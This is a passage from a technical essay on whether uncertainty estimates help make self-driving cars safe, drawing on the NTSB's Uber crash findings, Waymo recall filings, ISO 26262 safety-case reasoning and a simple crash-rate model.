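A warning to the operator would have been less reliable. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver had to brake fully no later than about two seconds before impact. If an alert had sounded at the third label change, the operator would have had between 0.7 and 1.8 seconds to look up from her phone, understand the scene and brake. The NTSB also notes that people become worse at detecting an automated system's failures when failures are rare. This is a problem for any plan that relies on a human to take over, including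 the one Amini and colleagues propose.

The NTSB does not report how often labels changed for harmless objects, so it is unclear whether Uber could have connected such a warning to the brakes. Uber's test vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, so one false alarm per trip would have caused about 50,000 unnecessary stops.

After the crash, Uber also changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the object's class changed, and to allow for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. It phased out the braking delay and left Volvo's system switched on. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is Uber's own claim, and the company already knew what the software had to detect.

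Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, found independent evidence that ordinary emergency braking would have helped. It recreated the collision on a closed course with a standard Volvo and a moving dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. None of the changes the NTSB lists uses an uncertainty estimate, so the accident does not show that one was necessary.

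### Waymo's recalls

Waymo operates driverless taxis in several US cities and reports safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In May 2024, one of its cars hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed. Nobody was hurt. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covers 672 vehicles, the company describes four conditions that together could cause such a collision:

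- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was no other object nearby that the car would have avoided.

Waymo does not define the damage score, which is presumably an estimate of how harmful a collision with the object would be. Waymo corrected both the software and the map.

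A map fault and a perception fault therefore occurred together, which is the kind of situation an uncertainty map is meant to reveal. But the perception system had detected the pole, so a low return count was probably not the problem. Sampled networks would have given a warning only if some of them had assigned the pole a higher damage score. Comparing the LiDAR scan with the map and flagging any permanent upright object on a surface marked as drivable would have been simpler and might have worked better.

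Some later recalls involved cars that perceived the situation correctly but responded wrongly. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit detected floodwater that might be impassable, but slowed down and kept driving. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing without stopping. The car already had the information it needed to stop, so another warning might not have changed its response. As a temporary remedy, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive if such flooding was likely. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that stopped or began to stop for a school bus, then moved off while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

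Other filings do not separate the two kinds of failure. The chronology in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, which Waymo attributes to the way the car detected the object or the way it responded. Chains are hard for LiDAR to detect. Rows of beams 0.2 degrees apart are 7 centimetres apart at 20 metres, so a thin horizontal chain could fall between two rows. As with glass, a pulse count would then wrongly indicate a good view of empty space.

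Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes cars that entered closed construction zones on freeways. In six cases in Phoenix in April 2026, the cars drove past signs closing the ramps. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo says the cars may have failed to recognise the zone or wrongly given priority to avoiding other hazards. An uncertainty warning might help with the first problem but not necessarily the second. The seven cases on one day also show that cars in a fleet can repeat the same error, as sampled networks can.

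In November 2026, Waymo issued another recall for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where police direct traffic. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the second recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. A network that processes only the latest scan could be confident in that situation because the scan shows an ordinary intersection with no officer, so the car has to keep track of the officer from earlier scans.

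In its filings on the pole, the barriers, the floodwater and the construction zones, Waymo gives no uncertainty values and leaves the field for the cause of the defect blank, so the filings do not show whether the cars had an uncertainty warning or whether it failed. Waymo claims, according to The Straits Times, that its cars greatly reduce injury-causing crashes compared with human drivers. Even if that is correct, a fleet-wide crash rate does not isolate the effect of an uncertainty signal. To measure that effect, Waymo would have to compare similar drives with and without the signal.

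### Uncertainty as a safety mechanism

A manufacturer can use a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to show that a vehicle is acceptably safe. In *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* (2020), Aravantinos and Schlicht, who worked at a self-driving company and at Volkswagen, asked how an uncertainty estimate could contribute to such an argument. They relied mainly on ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles.

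Safety is a property of the whole vehicle, so engineers cannot make a neural network safe in isolation. They first identify hazards for the vehicle, then set safety goals and assign each an integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest. From these goals they derive requirements for individual components, such as the network that detects pedestrians.

If engineers cannot prevent enough failures in advance, they need a safety mechanism that works while the car is driving. Such a mechanism involves listing the possible faults, detecting them and reacting to them. Aravantinos and Schlicht argue that uncertainty estimation can help with detection. The list must be specific enough to distinguish a missed pedestrian from a car mistaken for a pedestrian, because the two faults have different consequences.

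The main measure of a detection mechanism is its diagnostic coverage, the share of faults it catches. Aravantinos and Schlicht recommend setting an uncertainty threshold for each fault and measuring this share directly. This avoids having to judge whether an uncertainty value, such as a mutual information of 0.86 bits, is correct, which is hard because nobody can label the true uncertainty of an image. They also warn that sampled predictions all come from the networks themselves, so their spread guarantees nothing about the real world.

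They discuss a weak point in their analogy. ISO 26262 mostly uses such mechanisms for random hardware failures, whereas software gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. They argue that a network's errors are random for practical purposes, because nobody can predict how a small shift in a pedestrian's position will change the output. This is reasonable for borderline detections but less convincing when seven cars make the same mistake at construction sites on one day.

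The comparison predates ISO/PAS 8800, which covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, and does not discuss UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products. It mentions an early version of ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, only as an emerging standard. Its recommendations can therefore help identify useful evidence, but they do not summarize what current standards require.

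### Missed errors, independence and the fallback

High diagnostic coverage is not enough, because the car also has to respond successfully and avoid causing new accidents. A simple model includes all three:

$$R=\lambda(1-cr)+fh.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the hourly rate of errors that would cause a crash without a warning, $c$ is the share of those errors the warning catches, and $r$ is the chance that the fallback then prevents the crash. The second term is $f$, the number of false alarms per hour, multiplied by $h$, the chance that a false alarm causes a crash. Suppose $\lambda$ is one per 10,000 hours and $h$ is one in 100,000.

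| Errors caught | Fallback succeeds | False alarms per hour | Crashes per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | – | 0 | 100 |
| 90% | 95% | 1 | 24.5 |
| 60% | 95% | 1 | 53 |
| 90% | 50% | 1 | 65 |
| 90% | 95% | 10 | 114.5 |

In the last row, the car would be safer without the warning, even though the warning catches 90% of the dangerous errors. Rates as high as those in the early simulator study would be far worse.

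Measuring the share of errors that a warning catches requires many examples of each fault. If the warning catches every error in a test, 29 independent errors are enough to show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of such errors. Showing that it catches at least 99% takes 299 errors, again with none missed. At one dangerous error every 10,000 hours, collecting 299 would take about three million hours of driving. Engineers would need staged tests or simulations to collect them sooner, and would have to show that these errors resemble the ones that occur on the road.

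The warning also has to work when the perception network fails. As Aravantinos and Schlicht note, redundancy reduces failures only if the redundant parts are independent. Suppose a detector and a separate monitor each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their misses were independent, both would miss one pedestrian in a million. But if 5% of the detector's misses have a cause that also disables the monitor, such as a dirty sensor, both will miss at least one pedestrian in 20,000.

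A Bayesian last layer is far from independent of the prediction it is supposed to check, because both use the same sensor data and learned features. Volvo's emergency braking was a more independent safeguard because it was separate from Uber's software. When Uber resumed testing, it changed the frequency of its own radars so that both systems could run at the same time.

Engineers have to test the fallback together with the warning. *Centaur* (2025) reports a test on NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded scenes, in which the car's progress score fell from 86.5 to below 15 when high uncertainty triggered a cautious fallback path. The uncertainty measure that best identified failures also triggered the fallback most often, so it gave a lower overall driving score than a less accurate measure. The right fallback also depends on the place. Slowing down was not enough for Waymo on a flooded road, and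 stopping in a busy freeway lane could cause a rear-end collision.
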